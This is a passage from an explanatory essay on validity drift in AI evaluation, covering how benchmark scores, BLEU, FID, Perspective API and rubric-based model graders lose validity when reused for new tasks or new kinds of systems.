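If C and J are uncorrelated, the correlation between X and D is 0.8a. With a = 0.9, tutoring is mostly problem-solving and the correlation is 0.72, almost as high as on the original task. With a = 0.5, explaining matters more (b is about 0.87), and the correlation drops to 0.40. Adding more word problems would reduce the noise, but even a test with no noise would correlate with tutoring at only 0.5.

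In practice, models that are good at one skill are often good at others, because bigger models with better training tend to improve at many things together. Suppose that C and J correlate at 0.8 across models. This figure is an assumption, chosen for illustration. With a = 0.5, the calculation becomes

covariance of X and D = 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.8 × 0.866) ≈ 0.954

standard deviation of D = √(1 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.866 × 0.8) ≈ 1.30

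correlation of X and D ≈ 0.954 / 1.30 ≈ 0.73

The benchmark has no items about explaining. Its score predicts tutoring because models that solve problems well also happen to explain well, and anyone who checked it across a wide range of models would probably conclude that it was a valid measure of tutoring.

The prediction gets much worse among models of similar strength. A correlation of 0.8 can arise if general strength accounts for 80% of the variance in each skill and the other 20% is specific to that skill. Among models with the same general strength, the remaining differences in C and J are then unrelated.

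| Models compared (a = 0.5) | Correlation of X with word problems (C) | Correlation of X with tutoring (D) |
|---|---|---|
| C and J unrelated | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Wide range, C and J correlate at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Same general strength | 0.51 | 0.26 |

Some of the fall from 0.73 to 0.26 is ordinary noise, which lowers a correlation more when the models differ less. The correlation with word problems falls for the same reason. But across the wide range, the score predicted tutoring nearly as well as it predicted word problems, while among similar models it predicts tutoring only half as well as it predicts word problems. If all these quantities are normally distributed, the higher-scoring model is the better tutor in about 76% of pairs from the wide range, but in only 58% of pairs with the same general strength. Someone choosing a product is usually comparing a few similar models, so the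 lower figure is the relevant one.

Real benchmarks show a similar contrast between wide and narrow comparisons. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) used open models' answers to every item in five benchmarks. After adjusting for ability, they selected the items that gave the least advantage to particular model families, such as Llama or Qwen. When they ranked the models again on those items alone, the overall order hardly changed, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.95.

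On four of the five benchmarks, however, 31% to 47% of pairs of models from different families that had started within one percentage point of each other swapped places. Random selections of the same size and mix typically reversed 11% to 25% of those pairs. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the chosen items reversed no more pairs than random ones did. Zheng and Yang changed the mix of items, not the task, so they did not measure validity drift. But their results show that overall correlation can be high even when many closely scored models change order.

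Training can also make the prediction wrong. Suppose a team fits a line to the wide range of models above and expects tutoring to rise by 0.954 for each point of X. New training data then raises a model's C by 1 and leaves J unchanged. The score rises by 0.8 on average, so the team forecasts a tutoring gain of 0.76, but the actual gain is 0.5. If the training also lowered J by 0.6, the score would still rise by 0.8, but tutoring would get slightly worse. The forecast was reasonable for the earlier models because their problem-solving and explaining had improved together.

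### Problems that resemble validity drift

*Contamination* means that test items, or close copies of them, have got into a model's training data. The model then does better on those items than on new ones of the same kind, so its score doesn't generalize. Drift can occur even when the score does generalize. For example, a model may solve new word problems as well as old ones and still be a bad tutor. The boundary between contamination and drift is partly a matter of convention, since a contaminated model could be seen as another changed test-taker, but the distinction is useful because the two need different remedies. New items of the same kind can fix contamination, but they still won't test a skill that the old items never tested.

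*Saturation* means that the scores of the models being compared have bunched together. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, notes that this can happen below the maximum score as well as near it. It cites a study that rated 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. A saturated test can still support a modest claim, such as that all the leading models can do grade-school word problems. A test can also measure the wrong thing even when its scores are well spread out.

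Some attempts to rate benchmarks don't account for this distinction. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) graded 158 benchmarks on how well they separate models, how much room for improvement they leave and how many capable models report results on them. These measures are useful, and GSM8K's rank of 140th seems fair for a test that is easy for current models. But none of them compares a score with the capability people cite it for, so a benchmark could do well on all three and still have drifted badly.

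*Overfitting through repeated submissions* can happen even if the test items stay secret. A developer who submits many versions of a model and keeps the best scorer partly selects for luck on those items. As with contamination, the advantage shrinks on new items from the same source.

*Goodhart's law* says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Ulurmak and Kurban use a well-known division of it into four types, which the tutoring example can illustrate:

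- In the regressional type, picking the top scorer also picks the luckiest.
- In the extremal type, the link between score and tutoring holds for ordinary scores but fails for exceptional ones.
- In the causal type, someone raises the score without raising the skill that used to go with it, as when training improves C and leaves J alone.
- In the adversarial type, someone exploits the test on purpose.

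A symptom such as a score that rises while real performance doesn't is not enough to tell which mechanism is at work. Goodhart's law applies only when someone selects or trains models using the score. Validity drift can happen without this, since a company could misread the score of a model whose developers had never heard of the benchmark. The two overlap when a developer trains for the old score and then cites it as evidence of ability on a new task.

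*Concept shift* is a change in what counts as the right answer. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes it from data drift, in which the inputs change but the right response to each stays the same. A question written in 2020 might ask which country has the most people, with "China" in the answer key. India has since overtaken China, so a model that answers correctly is now marked wrong. The task, test-taker and claim have not changed, and experts who marked the items again today would find the error.

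*Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes several reasons for retiring benchmarks. One of them, "semantic drift", is similar to validity drift, but a separate reason, assumptions that no longer hold, is closer. One of the paper's examples is a test of finding a single fact. Systems that answer questions from a collection of documents usually have to find several pieces of information and reason about them, so their users can infer less from success on the test than they might assume.

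### When two problems occur together

A model's total score doesn't show which of these problems is present. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* notes that newer models tend to score higher on MMLU-Pro than older ones did on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro's makers designed it to be harder. The totals don't show how much of this comes from better models and how much from saturation or contamination. The paper proposes that evaluators publish every model's answer to every item, which would help find leaked items and outdated answer keys. It would help less with drift, because the answers give no direct evidence about a skill that no item tests.

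Suppose model A scores 94% on GSM8K and model B scores 84%, but teachers who read the models' tutoring conversations prefer B. A may have trained on the test items. Tutoring may also depend on skills that GSM8K doesn't test. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could write several hundred new problems following GSM8K's original method and give them to both models.

If A fell to 78% and B stayed at 84%, contamination could explain the disagreement, since the corrected scores would favour B as the teachers do. If A stayed at 94%, contamination would be an unlikely explanation. If A fell to 88%, leaked items would probably have inflated its original score by about 6 points, but A would still beat B at word problems and lose at tutoring, so contamination alone would not explain the disagreement. Drift would be the first explanation to consider. To confirm it, the researcher would need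 to compare fresh-item scores with teachers' judgements across more models, because two models are too few to show a pattern and the teachers could be wrong.

A drop on fresh items can be ambiguous, because the new items may simply be harder. When models did worse on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, the cause could have been researchers' years of tuning models to the old set or some subtle difference in the new photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the drop was smaller for newer, more accurate models, which counted against tuning, because years of tuning should have made the drop grow or at least not shrink. The researchers who rebuilt the test therefore attributed the drop to small differences in how they had collected the photographs. In the example of A and B, model B's unchanged score suggests that the fresh problems were about as hard as the old ones.

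### Two formal results from 2026

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a mathematical model of how benchmarks lose their value, or depreciate. They write a system's score as

s = q + ξ + ε / B

where q is the system's true quality, ξ is systematic bias, ε is random noise and B is what they call the benchmark's validity. A larger B means less noise. Because B divides the noise, halving it makes the variance of the noise four times as large.

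The benchmark score B is a weighted sum over the items. An item provides the most useful information when its difficulty matches the ability of the best current models. It provides less as models surpass that difficulty, if it has leaked, or if developers have learned to optimise for it. As models improve, the useful information therefore comes from fewer and harder items.

Only experts can write such items, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost rises faster and faster with difficulty. They also assume that whoever pays for a benchmark receives only part of its value to society. Under these assumptions, private producers spend too little on keeping benchmarks valid. This resembles the earlier example of reuse, where a team's costs differed from the field's.

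This model describes saturation and contamination well but leaves out almost all of validity drift. Its equation has a single quality q and no successor task. A test that measures the wrong thing appears only in the bias term ξ, which does not change over time. In this model, a benchmark with unleaked items of the right difficulty therefore has high validity regardless of what people conclude from its scores. In the tutoring example, depreciation would be growth in the noise e. Drift lowers the correlation between the score and the capability of interest even if the noise stays the same, because that capability depends on J as well as C.

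*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies repeated submissions to a hidden test set. Earlier work had offered an explanation for why leaderboards often stay reliable through years of use. If a leaderboard announces a result only when a new model clearly beats the previous best, most submissions reveal nothing about the hidden items. The number of items needed for accurate results then grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions.

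That reasoning assumes a single ranking. Modern benchmarks often report several tasks, and users may weight them differently. Suppose three models have error rates of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10% on two tasks. The 40%/40% model wins if both tasks count equally, but the 90%/10% model wins if only the second task matters. With more tasks, many more submissions can be best under some weighting, and each of these can reveal a little about the hidden items.

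Allouah and Duchi prove that for any fixed number of criteria, the required test size grows with log k, where k is the number of submissions. But once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k, the required size grows with √k. If submissions rise from a thousand to a million, log k only doubles, while √k rises from about 32 to 1,000. These are worst-case growth rates and don't determine how many items a particular benchmark needs.

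They also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. Their program submitted thousands of random "routers", each sending some questions to one language model and the rest to another. It used the leaderboard's replies to choose which routers to keep, then combined them by majority vote into a final entry. They counted a false winner when the final entry came first on the reused items but not on items they had held back. This happened in 48.5% of trials on average when the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, and in 95.2% when it revealed task-by-task results for every entry that no earlier one had beaten on every task. The final entry did not come first on the held-back items in any trial.

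These were deliberate attacks, with 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem, and they cite a study of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. Still, their result suggests that a benchmark can become harder to reuse safely as people rely on it for more kinds of decisions.

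Their standard of success is accuracy on fresh data from the same population. This covers the generalization step but not extrapolation to a new task. A leaderboard that met the standard could for years identify the model that is best at solving word problems, but a company choosing a tutor would still have to find out which model can explain them.

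## Automatic metrics moved to new tasks

Researchers have applied at least three automatic graders to new tasks without the original test items. They moved BLEU from translation to conversation, an ImageNet classifier from labelling photographs to judging generated pictures, and Perspective API from online comments to the output of language models. Much of this reuse is now in the past, although all three graders stayed in use after they were first criticised. For BLEU and the image metrics, researchers also compared the scores with human judgement, which shows where the two disagree.

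### BLEU in translation

Papineni, Roukos, Ward and Zhu published BLEU in 2002 as a quick check for developers of machine translation systems. A developer who changes a system every few days can't wait for human judges each time. BLEU compares the system's output with a reference translation written by a person, on the assumption that a good translation will share many words and phrases with the reference.

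An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU uses a precision:

pₙ = n-grams in the output that match the reference / all n-grams in the output

Matches are subject to *clipping*, which means that a repeated n-gram counts only as often as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, an output consisting of "the" seven times would have a perfect p₁ against any reference containing "the". Precision alone would also favour very short outputs, so there is a *brevity penalty*, where c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference:

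BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Suppose the reference is "The committee postponed the vote until Friday morning" and the system writes "The committee delayed the vote until Friday". Six of the output's seven words match, as do four of its six word pairs, two of its five triples and one of its four four-word sequences. The geometric mean of these precisions is 0.49. The output has seven words and the reference has eight, so BLEU multiplies this by a brevity penalty of 0.87, which gives a score of 0.42.

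If the system had written "postponed", every precision would have been 1 and the score 0.87. The harmless synonym therefore lowered the score by 0.45, while leaving out "morning", which could make somebody miss the vote, lowered it by only 0.13. Developers normally compute BLEU for a whole test set, and over thousands of sentences accidents like this partly cancel out. The metric's designers also meant it to be used with several references per sentence, one of which might have contained "delayed". *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) points out that researchers had come to use just one.

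Researchers can test whether the assumption holds well enough by scoring the same systems with BLEU and with human judges and correlating the results. Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, collected 284 such correlations from 34 papers. He compares BLEU to a surrogate endpoint in medicine, such as viral load when it is used instead of survival to judge an AIDS drug. He therefore took his thresholds from medicine, calling a correlation high at 0.85 or above, medium from 0.70 up to 0.85, and low below 0.70.

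The correlations were mostly medium or high for whole translation systems, but poor for individual translated texts. For natural language generation, where a program writes text from something other than a text in another language, they were poor for both whole systems and single texts. Reiter concludes that the evidence supports using BLEU for its original purpose, diagnostic checks during the development of translation systems, but does not support using it outside translation, for grading individual texts, or as the main evidence for a scientific claim.

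The human judgements in these studies also have weaknesses. They all came from artificial settings, and the judges were usually paid individuals, crowdsourced workers or the researchers themselves. Only one paper compared the BLEU scores of whole systems with how well people did a task, and every correlation it found was low or negative. A medium correlation with ratings therefore does not show that a translation is useful to the person reading it.

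### Did BLEU get worse as translation systems changed?

BLEU has barely changed since 2002, while translation systems have moved from hand-written rules to statistics to neural networks. We might expect its scores to have lost validity along the way, as the test-takers changed. The record is less tidy. Reiter lists BLEU's correlation with human rankings at ten yearly translation competitions, from 2007 to 2016, always for news in German and English. For translation into English it was 0.40 in 2007, 0.12 in 2008, 0.90 in 2013 and 0.88 in 2016. For translation into German it went from −0.43 in 2009 to 0.83 in 2013, then 0.22 in 2014 and 0.78 in 2016. (The organisers switched to a different correlation coefficient in 2014, so the later figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.)

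BLEU's agreement with human judgments varies widely for what looks like the same task every year, but it generally rises. Mathur and colleagues think that rule-based systems explain much of the low agreement in the early years. Several strong ones competed then, and they tended to get low BLEU scores. By 2016 few were left, and people mostly preferred the statistical systems anyway. If they are right, BLEU agreed better with people partly because the systems it undervalued had dropped out, so a change in the systems tested can raise a metric's apparent validity as well as lower it.

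The 2019 competition's organisers found that in 7 of 18 language pairs, the correlation between automatic metrics and human ratings shrank as they restricted the comparison to the best systems. With only the top four, it was around zero or negative. This raised a new concern that the metrics had stopped working for good translations.

To test whether BLEU became less reliable as translation improved, Mathur and colleagues measured its correlation with human judgments in a fixed-size window of systems, which they moved from the worst systems to the best. For German to English, BLEU agreed perfectly with people on the order of the systems ranked second to fifth, but had a correlation of −1 for the top four, even though the two groups share three systems. Correlations among four similar systems are too unstable to support much of a conclusion, and larger windows showed no consistent trend with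 quality. The evidence that BLEU weakened as translation got better is therefore weak.

They found a more serious problem with very poor systems. One or two terrible systems can make a metric look excellent, because almost any metric can tell a terrible translation from a decent one. The contrast between wide and narrow comparisons therefore appears again in real data. For English to German, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.97 across 22 systems but 0.81 without the two outliers. For English to Kazakh, removing outliers lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.58. Removing an outlier can also raise the correlation, as it did for Gujarati to English, where dropping a poor system that most metrics had overrated raised it from 0.83 to 0.97.

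A researcher with a new method usually just wants to know whether system A is better than system B. Mathur and colleagues compared BLEU with human ratings on pairs of systems from the same competition. When BLEU showed a statistically significant lead of less than 3 points, human ratings showed no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. Even for leads of 3 to 5 points, this was true of about a quarter. Most published papers at the time reported gains of 1 or 2 points. In half of the pairs where BLEU showed no significant difference, people still judged one system better.

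Even so, BLEU has a good defence, because it is much cheaper than human evaluation. The 2019 competition typically collected 1,500 to 2,500 human ratings per system where it could find enough annotators. At that rate, a team testing ten versions of a system would need 15,000 to 25,000 ratings for each round of changes, while a program computes BLEU almost for free. Developers will seldom regret discarding a version after a drop of 10 points, and they can try many more ideas in a year than if they waited for judges. We think this justifies using BLEU for early screening, which Reiter's review also supports. It doesn't justify relying on BLEU for the claim in the finished paper, where the differences are small and other people build on the result.

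Better cheap metrics existed by then. Mathur and colleagues recommend three:

- chrF compares runs of characters instead of words, so two forms of the same word can partly match.
- YiSi-1 compares the meaning of phrases, using numerical representations of words in context from a language model.
- ESIM is a neural network that compares representations of whole sentences.

All three made fewer mistakes than BLEU when comparing pairs of systems, though Mathur and colleagues consider none of them a substitute for human judges. Other metrics had outperformed BLEU in every round of the yearly competition, but BLEU remained the standard. According to Slator, a translation industry trade publication, Marie, Fujita and Rubino reviewed 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and identified reliance on BLEU over all other automatic metrics as a major problem.

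### BLEU in conversation

In 2011 Ritter and colleagues built a program that treated replying as a kind of translation, with the incoming message as the source text and the reply as its translation. That made BLEU, a translation metric, an obvious way to grade it. The program beat its competitors both on BLEU and according to human judges, which was an encouraging early sign for using the metric on conversation. Other researchers then did the same, often with a single recorded reply as the reference.

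Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give an example of how BLEU can fail on dialogue. One friend asks what the other wants to do tonight, and the other suggests a movie. In the recorded conversation, the first friend hates the idea and wants to do something active. The model's reply accepts the suggestion and mentions that a film about Turing is out. Both replies are sensible, but they have no words in common, so all four precisions and the BLEU score are 0.

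Acceptable translations of a text can differ in word choice and order, but they tend to resemble one another because the source text fixes their meaning. A message leaves the meaning of the reply open, so an acceptable reply does not have to resemble the reference. BLEU therefore fails as a way to score replies, even though its calculation is unchanged.

To see how much this matters, Liu and colleagues asked 25 volunteers from their computer science department to rate replies from 1 to 5. The conversations came from two collections, casual chat on Twitter and technical help for users of Ubuntu, an operating system. They took 20 conversations from each and offered five replies to every conversation: one written by a person, three chosen or generated by models, and one picked at random from elsewhere. They dropped two volunteers whose ratings hardly agreed with the rest. The correlations below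 are rank correlations between the metrics' scores and the volunteers' ratings.

| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, runs of up to 2 words | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, runs of up to 4 words | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR (also matches synonyms) | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE (made for summaries) | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the volunteers against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

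None of the metrics correlated significantly with human ratings on Ubuntu. The volunteers agreed closely with one another, so differences in taste don't explain the result. Even on Twitter, the correlations for standard BLEU, which counts matching runs of up to four words, overstate how well it works. Only four replies scored above a billionth, and the correlation came from a small correction that gives some credit for shorter matches. Some of the differences BLEU detected had little to do with quality. Its average score for single-word matches fell from 0.17 to 0.10 when a reply's length differed a lot from the reference's, while the human ratings barely changed.

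The word-vector metric represents each word as a list of numbers, averages these lists over the reply and compares the result with the reference. On Ubuntu it gave one neural model 0.650 and two simpler models 0.536 and 0.571, each with a margin of error of 0.003. The small margin showed that the gap would probably reappear on more conversations. It did not show that the neural model's replies were better, because on the same conversations the metric had no detectable relation to what people thought of the replies.

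The study graded short replies one at a time, which may explain some of the metric's weakness, since Reiter found that BLEU performs poorly on individual texts even in translation. The sample was also small, with twenty conversations per collection. However, Reiter's review found low correlations for generated text even when people compared whole systems, so averaging over more replies would probably not have made the metric reliable.

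Adding references helps somewhat. Liu and colleagues describe a variant called deltaBLEU, which uses several replies that people have rated for quality. It had a weak to moderate correlation with human judgement on Twitter, but it needs the human labour that BLEU was supposed to save. Ordinary BLEU did not correlate strongly with human judgement even with several references. Liu and colleagues expect BLEU to do better in more constrained systems, where a planner decides what to say and the program only has to word it, because that task is closer to translation. They want this tested first.

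Liu and colleagues had no ready replacement. They suggested, among other things, training a model to grade replies in context, but worried that this might be no easier than writing good replies. Language models have since taken over much of the work of grading other models.

### ImageNet classifiers as judges of pictures

Generated images are harder to grade than translations in that there is usually no reference image to compare each one with. Image-generation researchers turned to Inception-V3, a network trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's classes, and used it in two ways.

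The *Inception Score* uses the network's final output. For each generated picture x, the network gives a probability to every class y. The score is

IS = exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

where p(y|x) is the set of probabilities for one picture, p(y) is their average over all the pictures, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. The score is high if the network is confident about each picture and the pictures cover many classes. If a generator's pictures are spread evenly over ten classes and the network is certain about every one of them, the score is 10. If they all fall into one class, it is 1. A generator that drew the same ten pictures a thousand times over would also score 10.

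Real pictures don't enter into this calculation at all, as *Generative AI in Vision* (2024), a survey of the field, notes. The *Fréchet Inception Distance*, or FID, fixes that. It takes the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before it decides on a class, for 50,000 generated pictures and usually as many real ones. It summarises each set by its mean μ and covariance Σ, as if the numbers followed a bell curve in 2,048 dimensions, and measures the distance between the two curves:

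FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr( Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^(1/2) )

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature instead of 2,048, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If real pictures averaged 5 on that feature with a standard deviation of 2, and generated ones averaged 4 with a standard deviation of 1, the FID would be 1 + 1 = 2. A lower FID is better, and 0 means the two summaries match.

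FID depends on ImageNet because its features come from a network that learned which differences between pictures matter by classifying ImageNet photographs. It still seems less tied to ImageNet than the Inception Score, since it doesn't explicitly use the classes. *Enhanced Balancing GAN* (2020), a paper on generating medical images, chose FID for roughly the reason that medical images are very different from ImageNet photographs and FID at least compares generated scans with real ones.

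Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, computed which parts of generated pictures most influenced FID. ImageNet has no class for faces or people, and in generated pictures of human faces the influential parts were mostly outside the face, around objects that ImageNet does have classes for, such as seat belts, bow ties and graduation caps. In pictures of cats, which have several ImageNet classes, much more of the influence came from the cat, though some still came from background objects such as washbasins.

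Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then tried to lower FID without improving the pictures. They produced 250,000 pictures with the unchanged generator and used an optimisation program to find a selection of 50,000 whose features matched those of the real pictures. On faces, FID fell by 66%, from 5.30 to 1.78. Across five collections of pictures, the drop ranged from 42% to 72%. They say that a 60% improvement would normally count as a major breakthrough and be obvious to anyone looking at the results. Yet they could see no clear improvement, and the pictures that the program favoured had visible flaws about as often as those it avoided.

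To check their visual judgment, they computed the same kind of distance with CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions and was not trained on ImageNet. This distance fell by only 4% to 11%. The selected pictures may have been slightly better, but most of the improvement in FID did not reflect anything people can see.

Choosing pictures this way was a deliberate attack, but the same thing can happen by accident. The image generator Projected FastGAN was trained with the help of a network pretrained on ImageNet. It reached about the same FID on faces as StyleGAN2, but people in an earlier study by Sauer and colleagues had found its faces worse and less varied. The CLIP-based distance was also worse for Projected FastGAN. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues believe that information about ImageNet's classes leaked into the generator through its training, so that it reproduced the details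 FID depends on more faithfully than it reproduced faces.

The generator had something in common with the grader, which could make the score misleading even if the generator had never seen a test item. Keeping the test pictures secret, which guards against ordinary contamination, would not have ruled this out.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for spotting failed training runs and for following a single run as it converges. They also think that when a small change, such as tuning a generator's settings, improves FID, the images usually look better too. These views rest at least partly on informal evidence from conversations with people who had together trained over 10,000 generative models. They would distrust FID for comparing generators that differ substantially in design or training.

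Researchers have supplemented FID more than they have replaced it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues advise confirming any gain in FID with a network that was not trained on ImageNet. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) argues that the usual metrics are unfair to diffusion models, a newer type of image generator. It reports a Fréchet distance based on DINOv2, a network that learned from pictures without class labels, alongside a human error rate, which is how often people misjudge whether a picture is real. For nine of the generators, the distance falls from about 1,300 to about 300 as the error rate rises from 9% to 39%, with only one generator clearly out of order. That is encouraging, but these generators range from poor to good, and a wide range makes any metric look better. The top two had the same error rate, so they can't show whether the distance separates close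 competitors.

### Perspective API and the toxicity of model text

Perspective API, an online service built at Google's Jigsaw unit, estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. It was originally used in online discussions, where it could help moderators decide which comments to look at first. The RealToxicityPrompts benchmark extended its use to language models. The benchmark gives a model the beginning of a sentence and uses Perspective to score the model's continuation. The scores show how readily the model produces toxic text.

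Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, use this case to show how a benchmark's grades can become accepted as the truth about what it grades. They write that Perspective's scores have become the presumed standard for classifying toxicity, and that larger test suites for language models include them, despite known limitations and biases. They discuss the authority the scores have acquired but don't measure how often Perspective and human readers disagree about model text. This case is therefore weaker evidence of drift than BLEU or FID, where people have measured such disagreement.

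Some disagreement is likely when a tool built to moderate comments is used to grade a model's output. A rude comment is usually addressed to somebody in the discussion, and rudeness makes people leave. A model may write dialogue for an unpleasant character, quote an insult in a news story, or argue politely that some group shouldn't be allowed to vote. A grader that relies on abusive wording could flag the first two as toxic and pass the third. Which of them counts as a failure depends on what the developer wants the model to do, and moderation tools weren't designed to account for that.

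Even if Perspective made exactly the same kinds of mistakes on model text as on comments, a larger share of its flags would be wrong if toxic text were rarer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader flags 90% of toxic texts and 5% of harmless ones. On a rough forum where 20% of comments are toxic, 82% of the flagged comments are toxic, which is good enough for a moderator who reads them before acting. If only 1% of a model's continuations are toxic, the same error rates mean that just 15% of the flagged ones are, so most of what the grader counts as toxicity is harmless.

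This can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose model A produces toxic text 1% of the time and model B 2% of the time. With the error rates above, the grader flags 5.9% of A's continuations and 6.7% of B's, which ranks them correctly. But if A writes more often about subjects that set off false alarms, and the grader flags 7% of its harmless texts instead of 5%, A's total rises to 7.8% and it looks worse than B. Rankings like this depend more on false alarms as models become safer.

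The usual defence of Perspective is that a benchmark of this kind needs a score for every continuation from every model, and paying people to read them all would be slow, expensive and unpleasant for the readers. Perspective gave different laboratories a common scale at almost no cost, and a model that gets very high scores on it probably does have a problem. But there is still no reason to trust small differences in score between models that rarely write anything toxic.

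Branford and Kraft report that Perspective is due to shut down, so the common scale is also temporary. After that, nobody will be able to score new models the way others scored the old ones. Any replacement, whether another classifier or a model grader, will have to be compared with Perspective on the same texts before its results can be related to the older ones. A grader that runs on a company's servers lasts only as long as the company maintains it, unlike BLEU and FID, which are formulas and files that anyone can keep.

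### What the three cases share

Each metric measures quality indirectly, through a resemblance that was useful in the original task. BLEU relies on resemblance to a reference, FID on resemblance in the features that separate ImageNet classes, and Perspective on resemblance to comments that readers had called toxic. On the new tasks, the programs still produced precise numbers, so nothing in the output showed that the resemblance had become less relevant.

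The errors of BLEU and FID are also concentrated in comparisons between systems of different types, such as rule-based and statistical translators, or generators with and without help from ImageNet. Both metrics are most useful to a developer who is adjusting one system. Two versions of the same system tend to share the traits that a metric wrongly rewards or penalises, so the errors mostly cancel out, whereas systems of different types may not share those traits. Automatic metrics therefore did speed up research and often ranked similar systems correctly, as their defenders hold, but they are least reliable for judging a new approach.

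Checking one automatic metric against another avoids the cost of human judges, but it works only if the two don't share a weakness. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues manipulated FID and found that a distance based on a different ImageNet classifier fell by 17% to 42%, which would have looked like confirmation. In translation, Mathur and colleagues found that more than half of the wrong decisions made by any one of five metrics were common to all five, although the metrics worked in quite different ways.

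Human judgement is the more convincing check, and it need not take much work compared with the research that depends on it. Liu and colleagues used 25 volunteers and about 5,000 ratings to show that BLEU was a poor guide to the quality of replies. Researchers had already been using it for that purpose for five years.

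## Rubrics and model graders moved to new tasks

Unlike BLEU, a language model can accept a good reply that shares no words with the reference. This helps explain why developers now use model graders for so much open-ended work, including reports, summaries and medical answers. But model graders are even easier than BLEU to move to a new task, because a model will grade almost any text against almost any rubric, while BLEU needs a reference text.

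### How a rubric becomes a score

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts given to its graders. Each prompt contains instructions, background material such as a list of known facts, the answer to be marked, and a numbered list of checks. The grader replies Yes or No to each, and a program combines the replies into a mark. In the paper's main set-up, an answer passes only if every reply is Yes. Other systems add up points or average scores from 1 to 5. The benchmark score is the pass rate or average mark over all the answers.

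A user can grade something else by replacing the background material and the answer and leaving the rest, including the checks, unchanged. No error message appears if the checks don't suit the new material. Unit tests written for one program usually fail to run on another, but a model asked whether a poem cites its sources accurately will still answer Yes or No.

### A short-answer rubric applied to a research report

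Here is an invented rubric for short factual answers, such as the year a bridge opened:

1. Does the answer agree with the reference answer?
2. Does the source support every statement?
3. Is the answer direct, without hedging?
4. Does it leave out everything the question didn't ask for?

A team now uses the four checks to grade long reports on whether a town should repair or replace its bridge. The reference answer is "repair". Report A confidently recommends repair but relies on a cost estimate from before a major flood. It passes all four checks. Report B points out that two inspections conflict, explains why the later one is more reliable, and recommends repair unless a survey finds damage to the foundations. It fails check 3 for hedging, probably fails check 2 because its reasoning about the inspections doesn't appear in any source, and may fail check 4 for discussing the flood.

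The town would be better off with report B. The rubric doesn't check whether a report found the important evidence, resolved conflicts between sources or stated what remains unknown, so it underrepresents research ability. It also penalizes caution and synthesis, which are strengths in a report.

Even check 2, which sounds suitable for both tasks, becomes much stricter. If each statement has a 99% chance of being supported and errors are independent, a one-statement answer passes 99% of the time, but a report with 200 statements passes only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰).

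Asgari and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write ten general checks for whether a text is faithful to its source, then applied them to news summaries and to answers based on several retrieved passages. The checklist passed 48.8% of the summaries that human annotators had judged faithful, but only 33.8% of the answers they had judged faithful. One check, which forbade conclusions beyond what the source directly supports, failed 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers, depending on the run. Answering a question from several passages takes some inference, which the annotators had accepted.

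The model knew about both tasks when it wrote the checks, so this wasn't a rubric moved to a new task. With only 40 faithful texts of each kind, the gap between 48.8% and 33.8% could also be due to chance. The high failure rate on that one check is better evidence that a requirement can sound sensible but be wrong for a particular task.

The rule for combining the checks can also be unsuitable. If ten checks each wrongly and independently fail 5% of good answers, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of good answers pass all ten. When Asgari and colleagues gave the grader the same ten faithfulness checks as a single paragraph and asked for one overall verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful texts, up from 41.2%. They think this happened because one doubtful inference no longer caused an otherwise faithful text to fail.

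### What determines the verdict

To find out what makes a model grader strict, Asgari and colleagues built 12 fictional cloud-computing systems, each with two planted security findings. They prepared 24 correct reports on these systems and 48 with a single flaw, such as a missed finding. They used a rubric with six handwritten checks per system and another with twelve, which Opus wrote after seeing only a description of each system. They presented the checks as a checklist, a paragraph and scores from 1 to 5, and tried the checklists with three Claude models as graders.

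| Rubric | Correct reports passed, across three presentations | Correct reports passed, across three graders |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written checks | 95.8% to 97.9% | 95.8% to 100% |
| Model-written checks | 4.2% to 8.3% | 0% to 4.2% |

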